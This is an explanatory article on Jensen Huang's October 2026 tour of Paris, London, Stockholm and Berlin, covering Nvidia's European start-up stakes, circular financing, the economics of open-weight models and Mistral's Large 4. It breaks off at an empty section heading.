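# Jensen Huang's October 2026 call in Paris for Europe to join the AI race

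## What Huang said in Paris, and the background to it

On Tuesday 13 October 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in Paris that "Europe needs to get in the race" to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia makes most of the chips on which companies build and run AI systems. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week*, put Nvidia's value that month at about $5.7 trillion, about eight times the July value of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment and Europe's most valuable listed company. Huang brought new investments and argued that Europe was behind, that openly published AI models offered it a cheap way to catch up, and that slowing down would be a mistake. He then went on to London, Stockholm and Berlin.

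### The day in Paris

Huang made his announcements in the evening, on the margins of a developer event called "Build-a-Claw", according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA*. FrenchWeb's *Jensen Huang en tournée en Europe* (2026) described his audience as hand-picked heads of French technology companies and representatives of the government. He named four companies in which Nvidia would invest. Doctolib runs a platform for booking medical appointments. Genesis AI, a Franco-American start-up, develops AI for robots. Pigment sells planning software to businesses, and Entalpic uses AI to look for new materials for the chemical industry. Nvidia did not disclose the size of any of the investments. Each of the four applies AI to a particular trade, and none is trying to build a general-purpose model to rival those of the American developers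 OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to an AFP report in Lecourrier.vn, *Le géant américain Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois start-up françaises d'IA* (2026), Huang presented the Doctolib stake at the event as a way to launch the AI revolution in Europe. FrenchWeb reports him saying that this was the beginning of AI in Europe. He also made the remark about the race there. Dina, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, interpreted it as the start of a pitch for open-source models, which Huang recommended as cheaper, easier to adapt and the way for Europe to close the gap. He said these models matter because users can customise them for their own languages and sovereignty. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*, he also argued that AI could drive economic growth and that companies could develop it safely, and he rejected calls to slow it down.

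Reports differ on where Huang gave the investment figures. AFP reports that he told journalists at least $8 billion had been put into Europe over the past year and another $2 billion would follow this year. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he gave the same figures at the event, and that Nvidia would announce the $2 billion within a week. He may well have given them twice. The timing matters more than the venue because outsiders can check a promise with a one-week deadline.

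AFP also quotes him as saying that Nvidia had invested immensely in every layer of Europe's AI infrastructure. dig.watch's *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA* (2026) covers his January talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he described AI as a stack of five layers: energy at the bottom, then chips and computing, cloud services, AI models and, on top, applications. On this definition, a stake in a medical booking service can count as an investment in AI infrastructure. Le Monde reported on 14 October that he had also joked, whisky glass in hand, that he was "the biggest VC in Europe" (a VC is a venture capitalist), a line that Basu (2026) repeats in *I am giving you money!*.

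Huang ended the visit by meeting President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. That evening, Nvidia posted on X that the two had discussed its investments in French AI, open source and AI safety. Macron welcomed the investments in his own post.

Huang had delivered much of this message in Paris sixteen months earlier. At the VivaTech trade fair on 11 June 2025, he promised to multiply Europe's AI computing capacity by ten within two years (AFP, *Nvidia trumpets European AI infrastructure push*, 2025). On the same visit he announced a multi-billion-dollar partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, which Macron called "historic" (AFP, *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push*, 2025). Reports of the speech differed in emphasis. According to the headline of Adamson and Chan's *Nvidia chief calls AI 'the greatest equalizer'* (2025), Huang warned that Europe risked falling behind.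 Caulfield's post on Nvidia's own blog, *NVIDIA CEO Drops the Blueprint for Europe's AI Boom*, emphasized his message that Europe was already building AI as well as adopting it.

The same thing happened in October 2026. *From Earth to Orbit, France's Ecosystem Delivers Agentic Computing at Scale* (Ives, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog dated the day before the Paris event, described France as having moved "from ambition to application". The next day, Huang told French founders that AI in Europe was beginning. Nvidia can use the first account to present Europe as a good place to invest, and the second to argue that Europe is behind and should buy more chips.

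### London, Stockholm, Berlin

Huang went next to London, where, according to Basu, he announced stakes in five start-ups from the stage of a converted church, repeatedly shouting "I am giving you money!" like the television host Oprah Winfrey. Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026) had already reported the gift of computing power to Britain on 14 October. In Sweden he unveiled a supercomputer backed by the country's leading industrialists and likened Nvidia's technology to a "time machine" that could compress years of scientific research into days.

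By Monday 19 October he was in Germany, where he urged Chancellor Friedrich Merz to make Europe less inclined to regulate. Euronews covered the visit that evening in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026). Nvidia held its developer conference, GTC, in Berlin from 20 to 22 October, and Huang gave the keynote on Wednesday the 21st to about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists.

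Huang's tone there was warmer than in Paris. *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Europe's AI economy is starting, and it's accelerating." He showed a ready-made computing centre in a box like a shipping container, which he said would cut the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days. He also showed software for confining AI programs that break a company's rules. Protesters briefly interrupted him with a banner telling him to "clean up" his business. He said in the speech that Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 start-ups in the preceding week, according to trend.at's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026).

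### Chips, models and "sovereign AI"

Nvidia's best-known product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first developed GPUs for video games, where a computer has to work out the colour of millions of points on a screen many times a second. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores and is good at long chains of different instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that do the same kind of calculation at the same time. This suits AI because a large model consists of billions of numbers, and running it means multiplying big tables of those numbers together, a job that splits easily among thousands of cores. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that joins GPUs into one large machine and the software for programming them. People in the industry call the computing power available for AI "compute", and Huang calls a data centre built for AI an "AI factory".

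GPUs do two kinds of work for AI, training and inference. In the main stage of training a language model, a program feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's numbers (its parameters, or weights) slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words can keep thousands of GPUs busy for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, without changing its weights. Each answer costs very little, but the total bill rises with every user and request, and programs that carry out long tasks on their own make a great many requests. Training a leading model takes a large cluster of chips that work closely together, which few companies attempt, but inference can run in many smaller data centres, including ones on another continent.

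A company that has trained a model can keep the weights to itself and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models, or it can publish the weights. Anyone with suitable GPUs can then download such an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further, for instance on Finnish legal texts or a factory's maintenance records. Users can keep their data in-house, and the developer cannot withdraw copies they already hold. Huang usually calls these models "open-source". A stricter definition also requires the developer to release the training code and information about the data, and many models described as open-source come with little more than the weights.

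According to Basu, Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" to mean that a country builds its own data centres and models, keeps control of its data and does not have to rely on US or Chinese technology giants. Huang had already promoted the idea elsewhere, and FrenchWeb cites two examples, both announcements of future deliveries. In May 2025 Nvidia and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced up to 500 megawatts of AI data centres over five years, with 18,000 GPUs in the first phase. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans for more than 260,000 GPUs in South Korea, with the government and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai as partners.

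FrenchWeb compared Huang's sales arguments in different markets. In Saudi Arabia he appealed to the wish to diversify away from oil, in South Korea to manufacturing strength, and in Europe to sovereignty and industrial competitiveness. Each time, the plan centred on Nvidia's equipment, networks and software.

### Who was ahead in autumn 2026

The strongest publicly available models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers were some months behind them but made the best open-weight models. This had become a political problem in Washington, where officials were considering in July whether to restrict those models over alleged intellectual-property theft and security risks, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Europe's best-known developer was Mistral AI, in Paris. It had raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, which Dina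 calls the largest round of any European technology company. Its newest model, Large 4, was in private preview when Huang arrived, and Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Mistral had trained it in European data centres on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Although Mistral stands for European independence in AI, Nvidia is one of its investors as well as its supplier.

### Three meanings of "the race"

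Huang's sentence doesn't specify which race Europe should join. An "AI race" can mean competing to build the strongest models, own the data centres, or use AI widely across the economy. A country can do well at one of these and badly at the others, so Europe's position in one is weak evidence of its position in the rest.

Building the strongest models is the contest that most resembles a race. There are few entrants, outsiders can rank them by what their models can do, and a lead in one year helps fund the next year's training. Huang seems to mean this contest when he talks about closing the gap with the United States. His remedy of adapting open-weight models fits it less well, because a European company that adapts a good Chinese or American model to Portuguese gets a better model without making Europe any better at training one from scratch. Mistral trains its own models, so it counts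 as a full European entrant.

Data centres need a different measure, either chips installed or megawatts of electricity supplied to them. The Saudi and Korean deals were mainly about data centres, which are also a good part of what Nvidia means by sovereign AI. Europe could greatly increase its computing capacity while running only foreign models. Data centres in Europe may also be foreign-owned. If an American cloud company fills a building outside Frankfurt with GPUs, Europe has more computing power and a German customer may get faster answers, but the American company still decides who can rent the GPUs and at what price.

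When Huang said in Berlin, "Every company in the future will be an AI company," he meant that AI would be widely used. The four Paris investments mostly reflect the same aim, as does the list of French customers that Ives compiled for Nvidia. Mirakl, whose software runs online marketplaces, brings a new seller's catalogue online in under two hours. In the Côte-d'Or, in eastern France, an AI system that helps to manage public buildings and nearly 5,800 kilometres of roads has cut operating costs by 10%. These are a supplier's success stories, chosen to impress, and they cannot show how common such results are among French companies. They do show that the benefit goes to whoever uses the model, regardless of where it was trained. "Race" is an odd word for this, because a French hospital that saves its doctors an hour a day is better off whether or not a hospital in Boston did so first. The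 word fits exporters better, since a German machine-builder that adopts AI late may lose orders to a competitor that adopted it earlier.

Nvidia can leave the word vague because it sells the GPUs that training, data centres and everyday use all run on. European governments have to be more exact. A training cluster for a company like Mistral, a grid connection for a data centre and a scheme to help small manufacturers adopt AI are separate budget items, and paying for one does not deliver the others.

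## The $2 billion: where it went and how it serves Nvidia

Huang kept the part of his Paris promise that outsiders could check. Within a week he had named 13 companies, of which four were French, four were German, and five were described by Nvidia as British. Nvidia gave no price for any of the 13 stakes, and Huang did not break down the $2 billion. The best evidence that Nvidia committed the money is that Huang's own total for Europe rose by about that much between Paris and Berlin.

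### From $8 billion to $10 billion

The period covered by the Paris figures, $8 billion already invested and $2 billion to come, is unclear. The AFP report in Lecourrier.vn dates the $8 billion to *l'an passé*, which can mean the calendar year 2025 or, loosely, the past twelve months. Eight days later in Berlin, Huang gave a single figure, saying Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in the past year, according to trend.at's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026). McHugh rounds this to $10 billion.

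The simplest explanation is that both figures come from one running total, which was $8 billion before the tour and nearly $10 billion after Huang's announcements. Adding the $2 billion from Paris to the $10 billion from Berlin therefore probably counts the $2 billion twice.

This explanation works only if "invested" is read loosely. Huang used the past tense in Berlin, but Nvidia had presented several of the stakes as plans only days earlier. EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) called the four German investments "planned", and Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) called the whole $10 billion a "pledge" in its headline. Nvidia had probably not paid all of it by 21 October. The total makes more sense as money Nvidia has either spent or promised.

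The $10 billion covers a year of activity across Europe, not just investment in the 14 start-ups that Huang counted in Berlin. About four fifths of it came before the tour, according to Huang's figures.

The money did not necessarily all go into shares. According to McHugh, it goes to "startups and partners". 钛媒体's *黄仁勋：英伟达已向欧洲科技生态投入近100亿美元*, a news flash from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that it goes into Europe's "technology ecosystem", in which Nvidia works with more than 12,000 partners. 张, in *英伟达百亿美元投资落子德国*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes that universities and research institutes will also benefit. A total this broad could include a stake in a robot maker, a contribution to a data centre and free computing time for a university laboratory. No one has said whether Huang counted Nvidia's gift to British researchers, which EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits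 $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes as computing capacity and not grant money. If he did, it would make up an eighth of the $2 billion.

The total certainly excludes Nvidia's September 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face, the Franco-American platform for sharing AI models. Nvidia's *High-Performance Computing* page gives the price as $12.93 billion, which is more than Huang's figure for all of Europe.

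Some of the earlier $8 billion can be traced, though Nvidia's share of each investment is rarely public. In September 2025 Nvidia, together with a group of venture capital firms, promised £2 billion (about $2.7 billion at the time) to British AI start-ups. That month Huang also said Nvidia would invest £500 million in Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out computing power. Nscale then raised $1.1 billion and, in October, another $433 million, with Nvidia among the investors both times. Nvidia also took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round that September and in a $600 million round at Quantinuum, an Anglo-American maker of quantum computers.

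These four rounds total about $4.1 billion, and Nvidia did not supply all of it. Even the full amount would be only about half of the $8 billion. Three of the four rounds took place in September 2025, more than twelve months before Huang spoke in Paris. Those three count if he meant the calendar year 2025, as AFP's wording allows, but not if he meant the past twelve months.

On 20 October, Huang said at an investment summit in Berlin that Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in Germany over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia’s Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom had announced an industrial AI centre in Germany costing €1 billion ($1.1 billion at the rate in AFP's *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom unveil 1-bn-euro AI industrial hub* (2025)). If Nvidia had paid for the whole centre, that project alone would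 have exceeded Huang's figure. So either Deutsche Telekom and others are paying much of the cost, or Huang left the project out.

The German figure and the full British promise add up to about $3.7 billion, though Nvidia may not have spent all of the British money. That leaves more than $6 billion of the $10 billion without a public breakdown by country. Some of it presumably went into companies that Nvidia already partly owned, but the amounts aren't public.

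### The companies on the tour

Nvidia announced the French stakes on 13 October, the British ones the next day and the German ones on the 19th.

| Announced in | Company | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Doctolib | Medical appointments and software for doctors |
| Paris | Entalpic | AI that looks for new materials for the chemical industry |
| Paris | Genesis AI | AI for robots |
| Paris | Pigment | Planning software for businesses |
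| London | Boltz | Open-source AI models for discovering drugs |
| London | Foresight | Software that predicts and reduces delays in building data centres |
| London | Hiverge | AI that searches for faster algorithms |
| London | Prima Mente | AI models for biology |
| London | Riverlane | Error correction for quantum computers |
| Berlin | Agile Robots | Robots for factories, logistics and health care |
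| Berlin | Avelios Medical | Hospital management software that uses AI |
| Berlin | Mirelo | AI models that generate video and audio |
| Berlin | Reflex Aerospace | Satellites |

The list has 13 companies, one short of Huang's 14. Tech.eu named the four French companies, Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) named the next five, and 张 named the four German ones. The fourteenth may be Swedish, since Huang stopped in Stockholm between London and Berlin. Besides the supercomputer, he is known to have launched a centre for start-ups there, and he may have counted that. Nvidia is setting it up with the foundation of a co-founder of the Swedish payments company Klarna, according to Euronews' *Nvidia joins Klarna co-founder’s foundation to launch Stockholm AI hub* (2026). 钛媒体 also lists Dublin among the cities he visited, but this could easily be a slip for Berlin, since the two names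 differ by one character in Chinese.

Boltz, one of the 13, may not be European. Nvidia introduced it as a London-based start-up founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, an analysis for the start-up publication Pathfounders, found that funding databases and coverage of the company's launch place it in Boston. It raised its first $28 million in a round led by three venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz of California.

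Most of the London group are small. Butcher reports that before Nvidia invested, Hiverge had raised $5 million, Foresight at most $41 million and Riverlane $125 million. Together with Boltz, they had raised at most $199 million. If Nvidia had divided $2 billion equally among 14 start-ups, each would have received about $143 million, nearly twice what Boltz, Foresight and Hiverge had raised combined. Investors do sometimes put that much into young AI companies, but it is hard to believe that all of these start-ups received it.

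More likely, a few large investments make up most of the $2 billion, or much of it never went to the start-ups. Doctolib could absorb a large investment. Shareholders who sold in April valued it at €3.6 billion, down from €5.8 billion in 2022, so even a 5% stake at the April price would cost €180 million. Butcher mentions "astronomical amounts" circulating in London on the day of the announcement, but Nvidia confirmed none of them.

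The pace of Nvidia's dealmaking is easier to establish than the amounts it invested. Butcher counts 14 European funding rounds that Nvidia joined in all of 2025, twice as many as in 2024. By Huang's count, Nvidia announced 14 European stakes in one week of October 2026.

### What Europe gets beside the rest of the portfolio

These sums may be very large for the companies concerned, but they are small for Nvidia. Dina reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in a single investment in February 2026, fifteen times what Huang promised in Paris and three times his total for Europe. Over the first four months of 2026, Nvidia committed more than $40 billion to shares in AI companies. That averages about $10 billion a month, roughly equal to Huang's total for Europe for the whole year.

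Nvidia's holdings in other companies reached $99 billion by July, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Such a figure can reflect rising share prices as well as new purchases, so it does not measure spending, but it shows how quickly Nvidia has become a major owner of the companies it supplies. In September, according to Dina, Nvidia was also considering investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic's stock market flotation, which would have matched the total Huang claimed for Europe.

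The European money can still be useful to Europe, since a hospital software company does not need $30 billion. But Huang claims that Nvidia's investments will help Europe get into the race, and if the race is to build the strongest models, Nvidia is giving far more help to the American company already near the front.

### How circular financing works

Dina notes that the companies in Nvidia's $99 billion portfolio buy its chips. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in companies that then spend part of the money on the supplier's products.

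Suppose Nvidia pays $100 million for new shares in a start-up. Nvidia has exchanged cash for shares that it can enter in its accounts at $100 million, so it records no expense. If the start-up then spends $60 million of that cash on Nvidia's GPUs to train a model, Nvidia records $60 million of revenue.

Nvidia's profit on that $60 million depends on its gross margin, the share of the selling price left after the cost of producing the goods, which has been roughly 70% to 75% in recent years. At 75%, the GPUs cost Nvidia $15 million and bring in a gross profit of $45 million, from which it still has to pay for research, staff and taxes. Nvidia has then paid out $115 million and received $60 million, so it is down $55 million in cash and owns shares for which it nominally paid $100 million.

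In general, if Nvidia invests *S*, the start-up spends a share *g* of it on Nvidia's products, and the gross margin is *m*, then the gross profit is *S* × *g* × *m* and the net cash cost of the stake is *S* × (1 − *g* × *m*). The result depends heavily on *g*:

| Share of the $100 million spent on Nvidia's products | Nvidia's revenue | Gross profit at a 75% margin | Net cash cost of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
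| 20% | $20 million | $15 million | $85 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $45 million | $55 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $75 million | $25 million |

Nvidia does not get all its money back even in the last row, because part of every sale goes to the companies that make the chips. Circular financing therefore gives Nvidia its stakes at a discount, and Nvidia still loses money if the shares become worthless.

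The deal looks much better for Nvidia when other investors join. If its $100 million is a quarter of a $400 million round, and the start-up spends 60% of the round on GPUs, Nvidia sells $240 million worth and makes a gross profit of $180 million. Other investors' money funds three quarters of those purchases, so that share is ordinary demand, although Nvidia's name may have helped to attract the money. Huang seemed keen on this effect in Berlin, where he urged other investors to move quickly into AI and suggested that Nvidia might otherwise get to the promising companies before them.

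The investment looks worse if the start-up would have bought the same GPUs anyway. Nvidia would then have made the $45 million without investing, so the stake itself has to make money. Many start-ups also rent GPUs instead of buying them, so the money goes first to a cloud company that may already own the chips. In that case, Nvidia sells nothing new until the cloud company needs to expand.

Investors worry about circular financing mainly because it makes demand hard to judge. The $60 million in the example appears in Nvidia's revenue just as a sale to a bank or a carmaker would, although Nvidia supplied the cash. If enough sales are like this, revenue can grow faster than the amount outside customers are willing to pay for AI. In a downturn, the start-ups would order fewer chips and Nvidia's shares in them would also lose value. Nvidia also expands its presence in the industry by giving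 guarantees, according to the AFP report in Lecourrier.vn. These are riskier than they look because they cost Nvidia nothing until the other company cannot pay.

Nvidia rejects the charge. In a memo to financial analysts in November 2025, it argued that it did not rely on financing customers to increase sales, that its investments were small relative to its revenue, and that the companies it backed earned their money mainly from sources other than Nvidia. This defence was reasonable at the time, but it became weaker three months later, when Nvidia put $30 billion into one of the largest users of its chips.

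The defence holds up fairly well for the European investments, though. Doctolib's chief executive said it would use Nvidia's chips but would also spend the new capital on hiring people faster, and salaries do not flow back to Nvidia. Foresight sells project software and probably needs few GPUs of its own. Even if the entire $10 billion had gone into shares and 60% had come back as orders, that $6 billion would be less than 5% of Nvidia's revenue of roughly $130 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and its sales have grown a great deal since. Circularity is a serious question about OpenAI and about companies that spend most of their money on GPUs, such as Nscale, but it explains little about why Nvidia wants a stake in a maker of hospital software.

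### Why Nvidia wants customers in Europe

Butcher has a better explanation for the smaller stakes. He thinks each British investment gives Nvidia's technology a place in a field that may need a lot of computing later. Riverlane has already worked with Nvidia on using GPUs to recalibrate the systems that correct errors in quantum computers. If quantum computing becomes a large business, Nvidia would like its GPUs to be part of every machine. Boltz and Prima Mente train AI models for biology, which takes GPUs. Foresight, whose customers include Google, helps companies finish data centres sooner, so they need Nvidia's chips sooner.

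Hiverge fits this account less well. Its software searches for more efficient algorithms, including ones that train AI faster, and these need fewer GPUs for the same job. Nvidia gains only if customers use the saving to train more or larger models. They often have so far, but they may not continue to.

Butcher's second, sharper article, *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups* (2026), turns to politics. Prima Mente was among the first companies to receive money from Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. So was Ineffable Intelligence, another British company that Nvidia partly owns and works with. Butcher thinks the overlap suits both sides, because the government can point to Nvidia's money as proof that it picked well, and Nvidia gets its technology into companies that the state has committed taxpayers' money to growing. He also says the gift of computing power will earn Nvidia goodwill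 with a government that hosts an influential AI safety institute.

This is a plausible reading of Nvidia's interests, but it is less damning than Butcher's tone suggests. Companies make strategic investments to suit their own business, and a start-up can still benefit from a self-interested investor. A condition that stopped European companies from using a competitor's chips would hurt them, but Butcher does not report one, and Nvidia has not published the terms.

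Nvidia also has more urgent reasons to look for customers outside the United States. *Nvidia's global power play* (Basu, 2026) connects the tour with trouble among neoclouds, companies that rent out GPUs they often bought with borrowed money. A neocloud has to earn enough rent to repay its lenders before newer chips make its own less valuable. In October 2026, the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, an American neocloud partly owned by Nvidia, fell sharply, as did those of several competitors, because investors doubted that the companies could service their debts.

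A fall in the price of a neocloud's bonds quickly affects Nvidia, because new lenders then demand higher interest and the neocloud can afford fewer GPUs. In the worst case, the neocloud goes bankrupt and its creditors sell thousands of used GPUs, which compete with Nvidia's new ones. Nvidia can't fully escape this problem in Europe, since Nscale is in a similar business.

Governments are attractive customers by comparison. They can borrow more cheaply than a neocloud, and those that regard AI as a matter of national security may keep buying when private investors lose confidence. Basu saw the Berlin speech as a chance for Huang to tell worried investors that states would pay for the next wave of AI spending because they considered it a necessity. Huang usually responds to talk of a bubble by saying that demand is still accelerating. In Berlin, Nvidia presented a package for such government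 buyers that combines its chips with a new family of open-weight models, marketed as "sovereign" AI. It is also working on national AI projects in India, Malaysia and Africa.

Nvidia is also under pressure because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. Butcher argues that Nvidia therefore has to "seed growth" for its products elsewhere. He does not put a number on the lost sales, but 14 start-ups cannot make up for them, however fast they grow. Large industrial companies and governments might, which helps to explain why Huang spent so much of a tour about start-ups with Macron, Merz and Sweden's leading industrialists.

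## How Europe could catch up: open models and robotics

Huang's advice that Europe catch up through cheap, adaptable open models may be good, though it also suited Nvidia, which was looking for new customers. In Berlin he added that Europe's skill in building machines gives it an edge in robotics. Mistral published the weights of its new model eight days later, allowing a fairly direct test of the case for open models.

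### Adapting an open model

A company that wants its own version of an open model starts by downloading the weights. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 304 billion parameters, take up 167 gigabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog. An ordinary laptop can store that much, but running the model is harder because the GPUs must hold the weights in their own fast memory.

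The company can then continue training the model on its own data. An Estonian insurer, for example, could train it on twenty years of claims letters, so that the weights shift towards the insurer's language and vocabulary. Changing every weight takes a lot of hardware. The usual method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight itself, the correction being calculated and a record of past corrections. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion weights, so training it this way takes about 16 terabytes. Nvidia's B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the job needs more than 80 of them.

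Most companies can use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large tables, and a table of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers has 64 million entries. Instead of retraining all of them, engineers can train two narrow tables, one of 8,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,000, and add their product to the original. The two narrow tables have 256,000 entries in total, or 0.4% of the full table. The add-on works well for specialist terms or a house style, but less well for a language the model hardly knows.

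Mistral has already trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026). The leading closed models also write good French and German, so Huang's point about languages matters most for smaller languages and technical vocabulary.

Finally, the company runs the adapted model on its own or rented machines. Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). This saves calculation but not memory, because the next word may need a different set of parameters. Mistral therefore also offers a compressed version that stores each weight less precisely and fits on four B200s. Compression has drawbacks. For its previous large model, Mistral recommended that companies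 planning further training use a less compressed format, which takes eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. That model's compressed format worked best with texts under about 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

### When an open model is cheaper

Whether running an open model saves money depends mainly on how heavily the machines are used. Suppose a company rents four B200 GPUs at $5 each per hour, or $480 a day. At full load they process 400 million tokens a day, four fifths of them input and one fifth output. A closed model would cost the company an average of $6 per million tokens. These are round, illustrative numbers, since real prices vary widely between providers.

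The company pays $480 a day even if nobody uses the GPUs. If it uses a share *u* of their capacity, each million tokens costs $480 ÷ (400 × *u*).

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 million | $24.00 |
| 20% | 80 million | $6.00 |
| 50% | 200 million | $2.40 |
| 100% | 400 million | $1.20 |

The company breaks even with the closed model when it uses 20% of the GPUs' capacity. An office that kept them fully busy for eight hours a day, five days a week, would use 24% and save a little. But if the system also took up $200 a day of an engineer's time, the break-even point would rise to 28% and the closed model would be cheaper. A hospital that works around the clock, or a software company whose AI agents write code overnight, could save much more. Buying too much capacity reduces the savings. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, warns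 that teams often take eight GPUs "to be safe" for Mistral Medium 3.5, a smaller model that needs only four.

The company could also pay by the token for an open model that someone else runs. In June 2026 Mistral charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for the predecessor of Large 4. With the same mix of input and output, that averages $0.70, well below the $1.20 that the company in the example pays when its GPUs are never idle. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged about $0.17 on the same mix in August, based on Willison's list of prices. Hosts can charge so little partly because they serve many customers with different busy hours on the same machines.

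Spheron's calculation supports this. The company compared Mistral's prices for earlier open models with the cost of running them on rented GPUs, and found that a customer would need to process between 350 million and 1.6 billion tokens a day to break even, which is more than one cluster can handle. Spheron concludes that running a model yourself makes sense for controlling data but not for saving money. Its advice is fairly convincing because the company makes its money from renting out GPUs and would benefit from saying the opposite.

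Huang is therefore right that open models can be much cheaper, but customers usually get the lowest price by sending their data to somebody else's data centre, and full control costs more. A European host might be a reasonable compromise, particularly for a company whose main worry is sending its data abroad.

### Mistral's Large 4

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months and opened a preview on 6 October. In *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, Stanciuc (2026) presented the preview as a challenge to Chinese open models. Mistral then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program strengthens the approaches that succeed. It published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned.

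The extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run code, from 28% to 41%. The table compares that score with its rivals' scores and includes two other results from Mistral's announcement. The score for Anthropic's closed model comes from Nolan (2026), *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

| Test | Large 4 | Leading Chinese open models | Closed model |
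|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 41% | GLM-5.3: 40%; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 31% | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of finished code) | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 19.3%; GLM-5.3: 17.8% | Not given |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 57%; MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 56% | Not given |

On coding, Large 4 had caught up with the best Chinese open models. It led two of the tests by about a percentage point or less, and Mistral described it as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3 on a broader index of coding agents. On security, two Chinese models beat it on the Cyber Index in Mistral's own chart, although Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Large 4 tied for first place on one part of that index.

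The American models were still well ahead. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 led Large 4 by about 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench. In a blind comparison of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases, but they preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%. Large 4 had mainly closed the gap with China, whereas Huang recommended open models as a way to catch up with the United States.

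Mistral chose which results to publish, and small leads can disappear when the set-up changes. Franzen found that the public leaderboard for DeepSWE, another coding test, differed from the chart Mistral supplied with the preview.

The evidence on cost is also mixed. On the index of coding agents, Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. But Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral has since made the model more efficient, but its cost per task would have to fall by more than three-quarters from the preview's level to match those models.

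Large 4 is also encouraging for Europe because its training run was small. Running Mistral's 4,000 GPUs for two months comes to nearly 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $29 million at the $5 an hour assumed above. That is less than 1% of the €3 billion in Mistral's latest funding round. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the later reinforcement learning, so the full cost was higher. Still, Mistral matched the world's best open models at coding using a 10-megawatt cluster in France, which Stock called "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

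Catching up with Anthropic or OpenAI would probably take much larger training runs, year after year. Nvidia's February investment in OpenAI alone was nearly nine times the size of Mistral's funding round. Mistral's research team has grown from three people to about 300, and the company says it will expand its training capacity. Until that capacity is comparable to the American labs', Mistral is more likely to lead among open models than to overtake the closed ones.

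Nvidia gains either way, as both an investor in Mistral and its supplier. IT之家's *黄仁勋又出手了，英伟达拟再砸20亿美元加码欧洲AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Huang's recent investments aim to spread open models and reduce the market's dependence on a few technology giants. Those giants are Nvidia's biggest customers, but Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Thousands of smaller companies running open models would be less able to design their own chips or bargain over prices.

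### The hardware bill

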